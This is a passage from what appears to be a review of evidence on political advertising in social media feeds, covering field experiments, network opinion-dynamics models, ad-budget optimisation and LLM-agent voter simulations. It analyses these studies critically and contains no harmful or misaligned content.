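Only the effects in the first column are statistically significant. The effect of the television ads disappeared within a week, so an early campaign can improve a candidate's polls without gaining any votes, and a survey taken straight after an ad is a poor guide to how people will vote on election day.

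It isn't clear that early ads in feeds have even a temporary effect. Across all the early experiments, the average immediate effect was 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.5. Only one of those studies tested online ads, along with television, radio and mail. Its estimates were −2.3 points for Facebook ads, −2.3 for online video and +3.0 for other online ads, none of them statistically significant. Excluding that study raises the average to 3.2 points and makes it significant.

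Most of the 49 experiments measured the effect of one additional contact. They don't show whether a campaign could sustain an early effect by repeating its message until election day, which is easier with cheap ads than with visits. Acronym's eight months of ads in 2020 came closer to testing this, but the public records don't include how people voted.

### A messenger whom people trust

A campaign can pay a creator whom followers already like instead of buying an ad in its own name. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, tested the influence of creators on 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 during the 2024 election campaign. From August to December, they encouraged participants to follow five new creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. Depending on the group, these were:

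- progressive creators who mainly covered politics
- creators who mainly covered subjects such as food or fashion but occasionally made videos with a progressive message
- creators who avoided politics

Some participants got only recommendations, and some also got $1 for each creator they followed. Others could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos. The main results come from the quiz groups, who reported watching 11 to 15 more videos per creator than a control group that received no encouragement.

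Both kinds of progressive creator moved policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with the non-political creators. They also increased donations to liberal rather than conservative causes by around 10 percentage points. People who followed the political creators became several points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. Turnout and other political activity did not change. The effects on attitudes were larger just before the election than in January, but the effect on donations was still present in January.

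Part of the gap in policy views arose because people who followed the non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think the quizzes led these people to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular there. The gap is therefore larger than the shift the progressive creators caused from people's original views.

Trust may explain why the mainly non-political creators did about as well as the political ones. Participants rated the mainly non-political creators as more informative and trustworthy. Each of their political videos also probably had a larger effect, since 20 percent of their videos touched on politics, compared with 77 percent for the political creators. In a more direct test of the messenger, another group received similar progressive messages by email and text, which generally had smaller effects. But that group also paid less attention,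 because it read short summaries and had no quizzes to pass.

Participants in the experiment followed the creators and saw their videos as organic content, so it did not test paid placement. The researchers paid the viewers, not the platform. Some of the videos were sponsored by a non-profit programme, the Better Internet Initiative, which paid all 20 of the mainly non-political creators and six of the 20 political ones to make about ten educational videos each. Managers of the programme helped to write the study but had no access to its data. Participants also saw the creators' other videos, so the results don't isolate the effect of a sponsored video.

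A campaign that pays for one post buys much less than this experiment delivered. Participants passed 63 percent of the quizzes, so the researchers paid each of them an average of about $113 to keep watching for four months. A creator's existing followers watch without being paid and may trust the creator more, which is why Chmel and colleagues think their experiment may have underestimated creators' influence. But existing followers may also already agree with the creator, which would leave fewer opinions to change. A campaign that boosts the post to strangers reaches people who have no reason to trust the creator. The experiment also doesn't show whether followers would trust a message less if they knew that a campaign had paid for it. US rules often allow creators not to disclose such payments.

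### The cost of changing a belief

Public health advertising gives the most precise estimate of what it costs to change a belief through ads in feeds. Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2023), in *Digital public health interventions at scale*, combined 819 randomized experiments on Facebook and Instagram ads about Covid vaccines. The campaigns cost $39.4 million and reached 2.1 billion people. The ads raised the share of favourable survey answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a starting level of about 56 percent. The cost per person influenced follows from two steps:

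cost per person reached = $39.4 million ÷ 2.1 billion = about 1.9 cents

cost per person influenced = 1.9 cents ÷ 0.0055 = about $3.41

The cost depended heavily on what the survey asked:

| Survey question | Increase in favourable answers (points) | Cost per person influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Where to get a vaccine | 1.23 | $0.77 |
| Whether people they respect approve of vaccination | 0.81 | $1.00 |
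| Whether the vaccine is safe | 0.62 | $3.20 |
| Whether they would get vaccinated | 0.10 | $17.14 |

The ads were best at conveying a simple fact. Their effect on willingness to get vaccinated was indistinguishable from zero, so the $17.14 estimate is little more than a guess. Athey and colleagues also estimate a cost of $5.68 per additional vaccination, but this assumes that changing survey answers raises vaccination by as much as differences between US counties suggest. That is a strong assumption when the ads had no clear effect on intentions.

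The average of $3.41 is much lower than for political advertising because reaching each person with the vaccine ads cost less than 2 cents, not because the ads were unusually persuasive. At the net $1.39 per person that Allcott and colleagues calculated for presidential ads on Facebook, a shift of 0.55 points would cost about $250 per person influenced. If the 2020 estimate for votes is right, the cost was about $140 per person who switched sides.

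The vaccine figure also counts survey answers, which are easier to change than votes. A candidate faces opposing messages from a rival with a similar budget, while a health agency that tells people where to find a clinic does not. Most voters in a general election also already have a party to guide them.

The vaccine figure is open to some doubt. Meta surveyed people in the treatment groups only if they had seen the ad, a filter it could not apply to the control groups, so the two may have differed in other ways. One of the four authors works for Meta and owns its stock. But the study covers nearly all the relevant experiments on the two platforms, so it avoids the usual bias towards publishing successes. Only 99 of the 819 experiments found an effect at the 10 percent significance level, when chance alone would produce about 82. A political campaign that ran a single test of this size usually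 could not tell whether its ads had worked.

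## How do network models turn an advertiser's weight into a change in opinion?

In the Mexican experiment, ads about local audits seemed to change votes even in areas where they didn't run, probably because people talked about them. Network models describe this kind of spillover with equations. Each person in the model has an opinion and a set of friends, the advertiser is one more influence on each person, and the equations determine where everyone's opinion ends up. Under some assumptions, an advertiser with 1 percent of the influence on each person can move average opinion halfway to its own position.

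### How friends average their opinions

Most of these models build on one that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 to 1, for example from full opposition to a new tax to full support. Each person has an innate opinion, which is private and fixed, and an expressed opinion, which friends can see and which changes. In every round, each person averages their innate opinion with what their friends expressed in the round before:

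new expressed opinion = (innate opinion + sum of friends' expressed opinions) ÷ (1 + number of friends)

Suppose Anna's innate opinion is 0.2, Ben's is 0.8, and they have no other friends.

| Round | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Long run | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Anna and Ben end up closer together but still apart, because each still gives some weight to their innate opinion. Their average stays at 0.5. In any network where friends influence each other equally, the average expressed opinion settles at the average innate opinion, so conversation alone brings people closer together without shifting public opinion overall.

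### Adding an advertiser

An outside source can move the average opinion in a network. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) adds sources that influence people but never change their own position. The paper is about biased news media, but the same equations can represent an advertiser.

In a person's average, their innate opinion and each friend's opinion have a weight of 1. For a person with *d* friends, the source has a weight of β(1 + *d*), where β sets the source's strength. The source's share of the total weight is therefore the same however many friends a person has. If β is 0.01, that share is just under 1 percent.

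If everyone has *d* friends, the long-run average opinion *m* follows in two steps. Let *s* be the average innate opinion and *z* the source's position. Once opinions have settled, averaging the update rule over the whole network gives

(1 + *d* + β(1 + *d*)) × *m* = *s* + *d* × *m* + β(1 + *d*) × *z*

Subtracting *d* × *m* from both sides and dividing gives

*m* = (*s* + β(1 + *d*)*z*) ÷ (1 + β(1 + *d*))

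The table applies this to a public with an average innate opinion of 0.5 and a source at 1, with β at 0.01. The last column shows how many rounds half of the shift takes.

| Friends per person | Source's weight | Long-run average | Rounds to half the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.550 | 7 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.751 | 35 |

Out and colleagues prove only upper and lower limits for networks where people have different numbers of friends, as they do in real life. However, their simulations on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, who averaged about 44 friends, gave results close to those for networks where everyone has the same number. With 44 friends per person, the formula gives an average of 0.66.

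### Why friends amplify the source

In the first round, the source moves the average opinion from 0.5 to 0.505 whether people have no friends or 100. The rest of the shift comes through friends. In the second round, everyone hears the source again and also hears friends who have already moved slightly towards it. This repeats until the pull of people's innate opinions balances the pull of the source.

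For someone with 100 friends, those friends make up 98 percent of each round's average. But friends pass on only a mixture of innate opinions and the source's message, so the long-run result depends on the relative weights of those two. The innate opinion has a weight of 1 and the source has a weight of 1.01, so the long-run average opinion is almost exactly halfway between 0.5 and 1.

Because so much of the influence is indirect, cutting one person off from the source barely changes that person's opinion. If the source stopped reaching someone with 100 friends but still reached everyone else, that person's opinion would fall only from 0.751 to about 0.749. An experiment that removed ads from scattered users' feeds would therefore miss nearly all of the effect.

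The amplification depends on how the weights are set. If the source had a weight of 0.01 for everyone, instead of a weight that grows with the number of friends, the average would be 0.505 in every row of the table. A growing weight is defensible for ads in a feed because ads inserted after every few posts make up a roughly constant share of what people see.

The model's weighting of the innate opinion is harder to defend. Ignoring the source, the innate opinion makes up 50 percent of the average for someone with one friend but only 1 percent for someone with 100, and people with many friends presumably have stronger convictions than that. If everyone gave their innate opinion half the total weight, the same source would move the average only to 0.51, however many friends people had. The advertiser's power in this model therefore comes more from the assumption that people with more friends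 rely less on their own views than from friendship itself.

### Opposing sources and repeated periods

A campaign usually has an opponent who also advertises. Out and colleagues model this with two sources, one a fixed percentage above the average opinion and the other the same percentage below it. Each person hears only one of them. If everyone has the same number of friends and each source reaches half of the people, the two effects cancel and the average opinion doesn't change.

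If one source reaches more people, its advantage can build up over time. Out and colleagues divide time into periods, each long enough for opinions to settle. When a new period starts, everyone's expressed opinion becomes their new innate opinion, and both sources reposition themselves around the new average. The stronger source therefore stays ahead of the average and keeps pulling it in the same direction. Out and colleagues treat opinion as radicalised once that source reaches the end of the scale.

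The next table uses their formula for people with 100 friends, a starting average of 0.5, a β of 0.01 and sources 20 percent above and below the average. The source above the average reaches the top of the scale when the average passes 0.83.

| People who hear the stronger source | Periods until opinion is radicalised |
|---|---|
| 51% | 255 |
| 60% | 26 |
| 100% | 6 |

Even a tiny advantage is enough if the process lasts long enough, because each new period turns borrowed opinions into convictions, which removes the anchor that limits the source's effect within a single period. Experiments on real campaigns give little support for the idea that borrowed opinions become convictions. In the studies that Kalla and Broockman collected, the effects of early contact had mostly disappeared when researchers measured them again.

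With an equal split, the average opinion stays at 0.5 in every period, but people's original innate opinions eventually have no effect. In the formula for the final opinions, the outcome then depends on who is friends with whom. With sources at 0.4 and 0.6, two audiences that have no friends in common end up at 0.4 and 0.6. If everyone has 50 friends in each audience, the two groups end up at 0.499 and 0.501. Campaigns in 2020 showed most of their ads to their own supporters. Where those supporters are mostly friends with each other, two equally strong campaigns could move the two camps' opinions further apart without changing the average.

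The balance is also fragile. Out and colleagues divided the people in the Facebook network equally between the two sources, did the same with a network of Wikipedia users, and ran the process 20 times on each. The average drifted away from the middle, towards 0 in some runs and towards 1 in others. Equal numbers of people probably didn't give the sources equal influence, because a source has more weight with well-connected people, and whichever source happened to get more of them had an advantage.

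### What the innate opinion and the stubbornness contribute

In an older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, people have no innate opinion and average the current views around them. *Multiagent Social Influence* (Tumu, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) adds any number of competing outside players to this model. In the long run, people's starting opinions stop mattering and only the players' positions matter. A single advertiser, however small its weight, would therefore win over an entire connected network. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's innate opinions prevent this.

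Tumu and colleagues also simulated three players with equal budgets, where a budget is the total weight a player can spread across the network. One player chose its targets carefully and the other two chose at random. The careful player's gain grew as each budget rose to 0.1, then shrank as the budgets rose further, because its rivals' random choices made up more of the total influence.

The other essential feature is that the source never changes its opinion. Out and colleagues also tested a source that updates its opinion as everyone else does. Its friendships are mutual, so the rule about averages now includes the source, and the public's total opinion can rise only by as much as the source's falls. If the source starts at 1, its opinion can fall by at most 1. Spread over 4,039 people, that can raise the average from 0.5 to at most 0.50025, compared with 0.66 for a stubborn source when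 everyone has 44 friends.

A source that adjusts its opinion has so little power because thousands of people influence it at once and quickly move it to the average view. Out and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny and peer pressure on the media are essential to keep them from biasing opinion. An advertiser is naturally modelled as a stubborn source, because a campaign that changes its ads after bad test results is still looking for a better argument for the same candidate.

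### When the feed responds to engagement

In the models so far, each source always reaches the same people. On a real platform, a ranking algorithm selects what each person sees based on how that person has reacted before.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the simplest version of this loop. It has neither friends nor innate opinions. The platform shows content at 1 to anyone with an opinion above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else, and each item moves the viewer a fixed fraction of the way towards it:

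new opinion = (1 − α) × old opinion + α × position of the content

If α is 0.1, a person who starts at 0.51 reaches 0.83 after ten items, while a person who starts at 0.49 falls to 0.17. The gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.66, and both continue towards the extremes. In such a system, one ad that moved someone from 0.49 to 0.51 could decide where that person ended up, because the platform's feed would keep moving them in the same direction at no further cost to the advertiser. However, this effect depends on the sharp cutoff at 0.5, and few real people are so close to a tipping point.

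The platform can weaken the loop by sometimes showing random content. When one item in five was random, opinions in the simulation fluctuated instead of moving to the extremes, and the gap between the two groups was smaller. Engagement fell as the share of random content rose, so a platform that depends on engagement has a reason to avoid random content. De Pasquale and colleagues assume that people engage only with what they agree with, but they point out that outrage can also drive engagement.

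A richer model gives less uniform results. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulate 500 users of an endless video feed. Each user has an initial opinion that keeps a weight of 10 percent. The platform chooses videos by the user's past likes and watch time and by their popularity with everyone else. Davidson and Ye varied how many different positions the videos took:

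- With only two positions, one at each extreme, users became highly polarised. Likes and watch time were both above 90 percent of the maximum.
- With three to nine positions, polarisation fell. One video position usually went viral and drew opinions towards it, most effectively when it was neutral.
- With 11 or more, most users found content close to their existing view, and opinions changed little.

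Changing the number of positions therefore reversed the outcome under the same algorithm. Putting more weight on popularity also reduced polarisation, because it made a single moderate video more likely to reach everyone. This result follows partly from the model's design, which measures popularity by likes from all users together, so two hostile groups can't each have their own viral video, as they easily can on a real platform.

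In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues combine the Friedkin-Johnsen model of users' opinions with creators who shift their content towards the audience the platform gives them. When the platform shows people only content they already like, users and creators form opinion clusters. Clustering is stronger when recommended content has more weight in users' opinions. An algorithm that also considers a user's friends and friends of friends produces fewer clusters but leaves users less satisfied.

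None of these three models includes an advertiser. They mainly measure how far people's opinions spread apart, while a campaign aims to move the average opinion in a particular direction. They are still relevant to paid content because the ad auction also favours messages that a user is likely to respond to. A stubborn source whose ads the platform shows mainly to people who already agree would have little direct effect on anyone else.

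### Priority users

Paid verification gives an account a ranking advantage without labelling its posts as ads. Ferraz de Arruda, Oliveira and Moreno (2024), in *Echo chamber formation sharpened by priority users*, simulate what such accounts could do on a network like X. The French campaign-finance commission barred candidates from buying X's subscription before the 2024 elections, on the grounds that extra visibility is a form of sponsored advertising.

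The simulation has 10,000 users, each following about eight others, with opinions from −1 to 1. In each step:

1. A random user comes across a random message and is more likely to post it if it matches their own opinion.
2. The algorithm decides which followers receive the post, based on how far their opinions are from the poster's.
3. Each follower who receives it moves 0.1 towards the message or away from it. The further the message is from the follower's opinion, the more likely it is to repel them.
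4. A follower whom the message repels may unfollow the poster and follow a random user instead.

Priority users skip the filter in step 2, so their posts always reach all their followers. Stubborn users never change their opinion and post only messages fairly close to it. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues use the word "ideologue" for a user who has both traits. They say an echo chamber exists when opinions form two opposing groups and people mostly follow users on their own side.

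| Special users | Starting conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Priority users who can change their minds | Echo chambers | Echo chambers weaken, but disappear only when almost 20% of users have priority |
| Stubborn extremists | Consensus | Echo chambers become as likely as not at 2.4% of users |
| Stubborn extremists with priority | Consensus | The same happens at 1.9% |
| Stubborn centrists | Polarisation | Opinion mostly stays polarised |
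| Stubborn centrists with priority | Polarisation | Opinion shifts rapidly towards consensus |

About 240 stubborn extremists among 10,000 users can split a network that would otherwise agree. Giving them priority lowers that number by about a fifth, to about 190, but the split is due mostly to their refusal to change. Among users who can still be persuaded, priority instead brings opinions closer together, though a real platform is unlikely to give it to a fifth of its users.

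The result for centrists depends heavily on the model's rule for unfollowing. People unfollow only someone whose opinion is more than 1 away from their own, and nobody on a scale from −1 to 1 is that far from 0. Centrists in the model therefore never lose followers, as real moderates can, and over time almost everyone follows them.

An earlier version of the model reproduced patterns of polarisation on X, but Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues could not check the priority effect against real data because X had restricted researchers' access. The thresholds of 2.4 and 1.9 percent come from the simulation and may be quite different on an actual platform.

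### The assumptions behind the large effects

The long-run average in Out and colleagues' model assumes permanent exposure to the ads. With 100 friends per person, the average takes 35 rounds to move halfway to that value, and a round has no specified length. If people update their opinions once a day, a six-week campaign would move the average from 0.5 to 0.64. If they update once a week, it would reach only 0.53. Once the ads stop, people's innate opinions gradually pull the average all the way back to its starting point, with half of the shift undone after about 70 rounds.

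Exposure also varies from round to round. A friend's opinion can influence someone online only if a post expressing it reaches them, and most posts don't spread far. *From Content Sharing to Opinion Shaping* (2026) lets opinions change only through posts that spread from user to user. On networks made up of separate communities, the classical Friedkin-Johnsen model usually led to similar opinions everywhere, while in the post-based model opinions often converged only partly or stayed polarised. If posts carry less influence between friends than the classical model assumes, they will also carry less of an advertiser's influence.

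The evidence for the classical model comes largely from settings unlike a feed. *Cascade-driven opinion dynamics on social networks* (2025) notes that researchers have validated it offline, where people discuss a topic directly. Everyone in such a discussion hears all the other members, but a platform user may miss most of what their friends post.

A second assumption of the Friedkin-Johnsen model is that each person gives an ad its full weight every time, even if they scroll past it or distrust its sponsor. The ad's pull also grows with its distance from the person's opinion, so a more extreme message always moves people further. In the priority-user simulation, by contrast, a message at 1 repels a person whose opinion is at −0.5 three times out of four.

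Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study people who notice that their opinion is drifting and respond by clicking less. If the drift is large enough, such a person eventually stops clicking, and the platform then influences them only through their friends. Suppose everyone has an innate opinion of 0.5, the platform recommends content at 1, and people give 40 percent of the weight to their innate opinion, 40 percent to friends and 20 percent to the content. Everyone who keeps clicking ends up at 0.67. Someone who stops while all their friends continue ends up at 0.58, which is half the shift.

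The third assumption is that the weights never change. People in Out and colleagues' model can't hide an ad, lose trust in a friend or pay more attention as an election approaches. Every person also gives the source the same share of attention, although in 2020 half of US Facebook users received at least four-fifths of the political impressions.

Most importantly, Out and colleagues chose the advertiser's weight, β, themselves instead of estimating it from people's reactions to real messages. For people with 100 friends, a β of 0.001 gives a long-run average opinion of 0.55, a β of 0.01 gives 0.75, and a β of 0.1 gives 0.95. The same equations can therefore describe an advertiser who has little effect or one who persuades almost everyone.

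## How should a budget be spent in these models, and do their predictions fit the data?

A campaign can use a network model to compare ways of spending the same money, even without knowing how strongly its ads influence people. Researchers have used such models to work out when to advertise, whom to target and which individuals to recruit. Their recommendations vary with the model, and none of the researchers compare them with the results of a real campaign.

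### Broad reach early, likely voters late

In *Spread, Then Target, and Advertise in Waves*, Eshghi, Preciado and colleagues (2017) look for the spending plan that gives a campaign the most support on election day. People in their model have no innate opinions and keep moving towards their friends' opinions. The campaign can also influence people through several channels, such as television, billboards or email lists. Each has its own cost and audience, and may attract some people while putting others off.

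The researchers used optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a changing system towards a goal. For every channel and moment, they calculated how much an extra dollar would add to the final vote. Under the best plan, a campaign buys the most valuable moments first until the budget runs out.

One of their examples has seven people and two equally expensive channels. One person is certain to vote and the others each have a 1 to 10 percent chance, with an average of 18.4 percent across all seven. Channel 1 attracts three unlikely voters and puts off one person, for a net push on two people. Channel 2 attracts the certain voter and one other person and puts off one, for a net push on one person. The table gives the value of a small push through each channel.

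| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early: average chance of voting × net people pushed | 0.184 × 2 = 0.37 | 0.184 × 1 = 0.18 |
| Just before the election: sum of the affected people's own chances | 0.03 − 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.17 | −0.03 + 0.02 + 1.00 = 0.99 |

Channel 1 is worth twice as much as channel 2 early on, but channel 2 is worth almost six times as much at the end. In this model, conversation spreads a push evenly across the network without weakening the total. Given enough time, it doesn't matter who gets the push first, so the campaign should buy the cheapest reach. Just before the election, there is no time for an opinion to spread, so the campaign should target people who will vote.

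The best plan also uses each channel either at full strength or not at all, often in waves separated by pauses. This holds only if each extra unit of advertising costs no more than the one before. Ali and colleagues found that the price on Facebook rose as an ad reached more people, which is a reason to spend more steadily.

The case for spending early also depends on people having no innate opinions. If innate opinions pulled everyone back at the same rate, the ranking of channels at any given moment would stay the same, but the effect of early spending would partly wear off by election day. The early effects that Kalla and Broockman collected also mostly faded, so real campaigns probably have less reason to start early than the model implies.

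Eshghi and colleagues also tried their method on a network of 84 students at MIT before the 2008 presidential election. They imagined that Barack Obama's campaign could send literature to eight dormitory floors and five year groups. In the model, their plan gained 39.0 expected votes, compared with 30.0 for the best of four simpler rules that favoured well-connected groups. That is 30 percent more, although the article's text says 26 percent. The researchers assumed how strongly the literature would affect people, and that it would attract liberals and repel conservatives.

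### When to spend on committed opponents

In the voter model, each person supports either A or B and occasionally copies a randomly chosen contact. An advertiser for A acts as an extra contact who never changes sides. In *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (2020), Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues add voters who are biased against A and sometimes refuse to copy it. They then look for the budget split that gives A the largest long-run vote share.

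Let *a* be the average weight of the ads relative to all of a person's other contacts together, *ρ* the share of biased voters, and *q* the chance that a biased voter refuses to copy A. If everyone is in contact with everyone else and the whole budget goes to unbiased voters, their formula simplifies to

vote share = *a*(1 − *ρ*) ÷ (*q* × (*a* + *ρ*(1 − *ρ*)))

with a maximum of 100 percent. The next table applies their full solution to an electorate in which 20 percent of voters are biased and refuse half the time.

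| Budget (*a*) | Best share to spend on biased voters | A's vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 9% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 38% |
| 0.10 | 34% | 64% |
| 0.15 | 56% | 89% |
| 0.18 | 63% | 100% |

Unbiased voters are easier to win, so a small budget should go entirely to them. But as more of them come to support A, more of the ads reach people who already agree. In this example, any spending beyond about 0.066 should therefore go to biased voters. The more stubborn these opponents are, the larger the budget has to be before any of it should go to them.

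Romero Moreno and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated networks where a few people have far more contacts than the rest. With a large budget or mildly biased opponents, the campaign should favour well-connected people. With a small budget or very stubborn opponents, it should favour people with few contacts, because ads shown to them have less competition.

The vote shares are unrealistic as forecasts. The model has no rival advertiser, and the only bias in it is against A, so A would disappear without the ads. If nobody were biased, any budget would eventually win over everyone. The advice on targeting is more useful, but it assumes that opponents cost no more to reach than other people, whereas Ali and colleagues found that they cost more.

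### Reversing a 50.1 to 49.9 race

Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, imagine someone who learns from reliable polls that their party is losing by 49.9 to 50.1 percent, and ask how few people this person would have to recruit to reverse the result. They use the Friedkin-Johnsen model and treat an expressed opinion above 0.5 as a vote for one party and one below 0.5 as a vote for the other, so the median opinion decides the election.

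The campaign's recruits are called "stooges", after the actors in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. A recruit's innate opinion stays the same, but the campaign changes the recruit's resistance, the share of weight given to that opinion. Recruits who privately agree with the campaign get a resistance of 1, so their opinions never change. Those who disagree get a resistance of 0, so they adopt the average of their friends' opinions.

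Ristache and colleagues prove that, under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a choice of recruits within any fixed factor of the best one. They therefore tested three approximate methods. Two adjust everyone's resistance gradually, one using a smoothed median and the other a smoothed count of votes. The third adds one recruit at a time. On Twitter networks of about 800 to 7,100 users, a small percentage of users was usually enough to reverse the majority, and the smoothed median generally needed the fewest.

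Part of the reason is that many of these contests were already fairly close. In one network of tweets about Russia, the median opinion was 0.05 but the average was 0.49, which is possible only if more than 40 percent of users were above 0.5.

The recruits also can't change anyone else's vote in most of these networks. In 12 of the 14 Twitter networks, every innate opinion is either 0 or 1, and everyone starts with a resistance of one half. The expressed opinion of a user with an innate opinion of 0 is then

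½ × 0 + ½ × friends' average

The opinion of a user at 0 can't exceed 0.5, even if all the user's friends are at 1. The user changes sides only if the campaign lowers that user's own resistance, and the same is true in reverse for a user at 1. The elections in these networks therefore flip because the campaign changes the votes of the people it recruits, not because those people sway others.

An ad can't simply set a person's resistance, and the method requires knowing the whole network, which few campaigns do. But a race this close might be cheap to reverse without any network effect. In an electorate of 10 million, a lead of 0.2 points is 20,000 votes. The best estimate from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues is 14 net votes per $1,000. At that rate, overturning the lead would cost about $1.4 million if the opponent did not respond, though the ads might gain no votes.

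### Starting moderate and becoming extreme

People may also ignore opinions that are too far from their own. *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks* (Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues, 2026) uses a bounded-confidence model, in which each person averages only the friends' opinions that fall within a certain distance of their own. Opinions are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the distance ranges from 0.05 to 0.25 depending on the person.

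The researchers turned between 1 and 20 people in simulated networks of 1,000 into stubborn agents. Under the static strategy, these agents always held an opinion of 1. Under the dynamic strategy, their opinions started at 0.5 and rose to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The static strategy raised the average opinion from about 0.5 to between 0.55 and 0.7. The agents attracted people already fairly close to 1 and lost contact with everyone else, and using more than ten agents made little difference. Under the dynamic strategy, a single agent could bring at least 85 percent of the population to the extreme, because people followed the agent step by step and brought their friends with them. Extra agents could be counterproductive, because many well-placed agents gathered people around 0.5 so quickly that the group lost contact with those further away.

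In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, by contrast, a more extreme message always moves people further. A campaign that relied on one model could therefore choose the wrong message if people behaved as in the other. The dynamic result also assumes that people have no innate opinion and never become suspicious of an agent whose views keep changing. An anonymous account might avoid suspicion, but a well-known candidate could hardly pretend to be neutral at first. Tarantino and colleagues add that the dynamic strategy takes longer and would cost more.

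### Why removing one person's ads reveals so little

An experiment that finds only a small effect does not by itself disprove a network model. Suppose that everyone has *d* friends and the same innate opinion *s*, and that an advertiser has brought everyone to a long-run opinion of *m*. The total effect of the ads is *m* − *s*. An experimenter now removes the ads from one user's feed, while the user's friends still see them and stay at about *m*. The user's opinion becomes

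(*s* + *d* × *m*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

The experiment measures the gap between this user and everyone else:

*m* − (*s* + *d* × *m*) ÷ (1 + *d*) = (*m* − *s*) ÷ (1 + *d*)

Comparing one user who sees no ads with everyone else captures only 1/(1 + *d*) of the ads' total effect, where *d* is the number of friends each user has. If each user has 100 friends and an innate opinion of 0.5, the advertiser's position is 1 and β is 0.01, the ads move the population by 25 points on a 100-point scale, but the user without ads is only 0.25 points below everyone else.

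| Friends per person | Total effect (points) | Effect the experiment measures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.45 |
| 44 | 15.5 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 25.1 | 0.25 |

The total effect grows fiftyfold from the first row to the last, while the measured effect falls by half. Researchers could hardly distinguish these cases with an experiment on scattered users.

A small measured effect is as consistent with a small total effect as with a large one, so it doesn't vindicate the models. Their large totals come from weights that the modellers chose. The multiplier can also produce impossible results. In the 2020 ad-removal experiment, the best estimate of the ads' effect on the vote was about one point. If people had 100 friends and the experiment had revealed only 1/101 of the total effect, the total would be about 101 points on a 100-point scale. Either the true effect on individual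 users was well below the best estimate, or spillover multiplies it by much less than 101.

The multiplier depends on how much weight people give their innate opinions. If innate opinions get a share *w* of the weight and friends' opinions get the rest, then by the same subtraction the experiment captures a share *w* of the total effect. In the table, *w* is 1/(1 + *d*), or about 1 percent for someone with 100 friends. Ristache and colleagues set *w* to one half, so the experiment would capture 50 percent of the total effect.

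### What experiments on whole areas can reveal

The proper check is to give the ads to everyone in some areas and to nobody in others, so that the people who see them have friends who see them too. But even this misses much of the effect if friendships cross the boundaries. If friends elsewhere stay at their innate opinion, the same equations give

shift in the area = β(1 + *d*)(*z* − *s*) ÷ (1 + *d* × share of friends elsewhere + β(1 + *d*))

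where *z* is the advertiser's position. With 100 friends and a β of 0.01, the shift is 25 points if all of a person's friends live in the area, 4.2 points if 90 percent do, and 1.0 point if half do. The Florida experiment by Coppock and colleagues was too imprecise to distinguish a one-point shift from none.

Enríquez and colleagues came closer to measuring the total effect in Mexico, because their comparison municipalities had no ads at all. Clean mayors gained equally in areas with and without ads. Taken at face value, this means that almost the whole effect came through other people, much as in the model with 100 friends. But the estimates are imprecise, so the true share could be very different.

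### Simulated voters

Some researchers have replaced the equations with language models that play individual users. These agents read posts, reply to them and report their opinions in words, so the researchers don't have to choose a number for each friend's influence. They can also run the same simulated election with and without ads, which is impossible with a real election.

Shirani and Bayati (2025), in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, tried to reproduce an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that Bond and colleagues published in 2012. In the original, some users saw an election-day message encouraging them to vote, and others saw a version that also showed friends who had already voted. The version showing friends increased turnout, but the plain message had no detectable effect.

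The simulation had almost 20,000 agents with demographic details from US census data and connections from a real Twitter network. Three versions of GPT-4.1 played the agents, with the more capable versions playing people with more education or more demanding jobs. An active agent saw up to five posts, chose which to like or answer, and rated how likely it was to vote. On election day, each agent decided whether to vote.

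The message that named other users again did better than the plain one, but the effect sizes were very different from those on Facebook. The figures for the original experiment are as Shirani and Bayati report them.

| | Facebook experiment | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout (points) | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Spillover for each unit of direct effect | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Direct effect as a share of the total | 18% | 70% |

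The simulation made the direct effect ten times too large and the relative spillover more than ten times too small. A campaign that relied on it would overestimate how much ads affect their viewers and underestimate how much those viewers influence others. Shirani and Bayati point out that their agents saw the message for up to 30 days instead of one, had few distractions and never met offline.

The instructions may also have contributed. The message appeared directly above the question about voting, where an agent couldn't scroll past it. The researchers also told the agents to engage more with posts that the users they followed had liked, so part of the social influence came from the instructions. The Facebook experiment may have been in GPT-4.1's training data, which would make the agreement on which message worked better less impressive.

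The simulation confirms that comparing individual users can miss spillover. When Shirani and Bayati showed the message to everyone, turnout rose by 5.6 points, but comparing agents who had seen it with agents who had not gave an estimate of only 3.9 points. The comparison missed 30 percent of the effect, far less than the 99 percent missed in the network with 100 friends. The share missed in the original experiment lies between the two, but a message about which friends have voted is almost designed to spread, so a typical campaign ad may spill over less.

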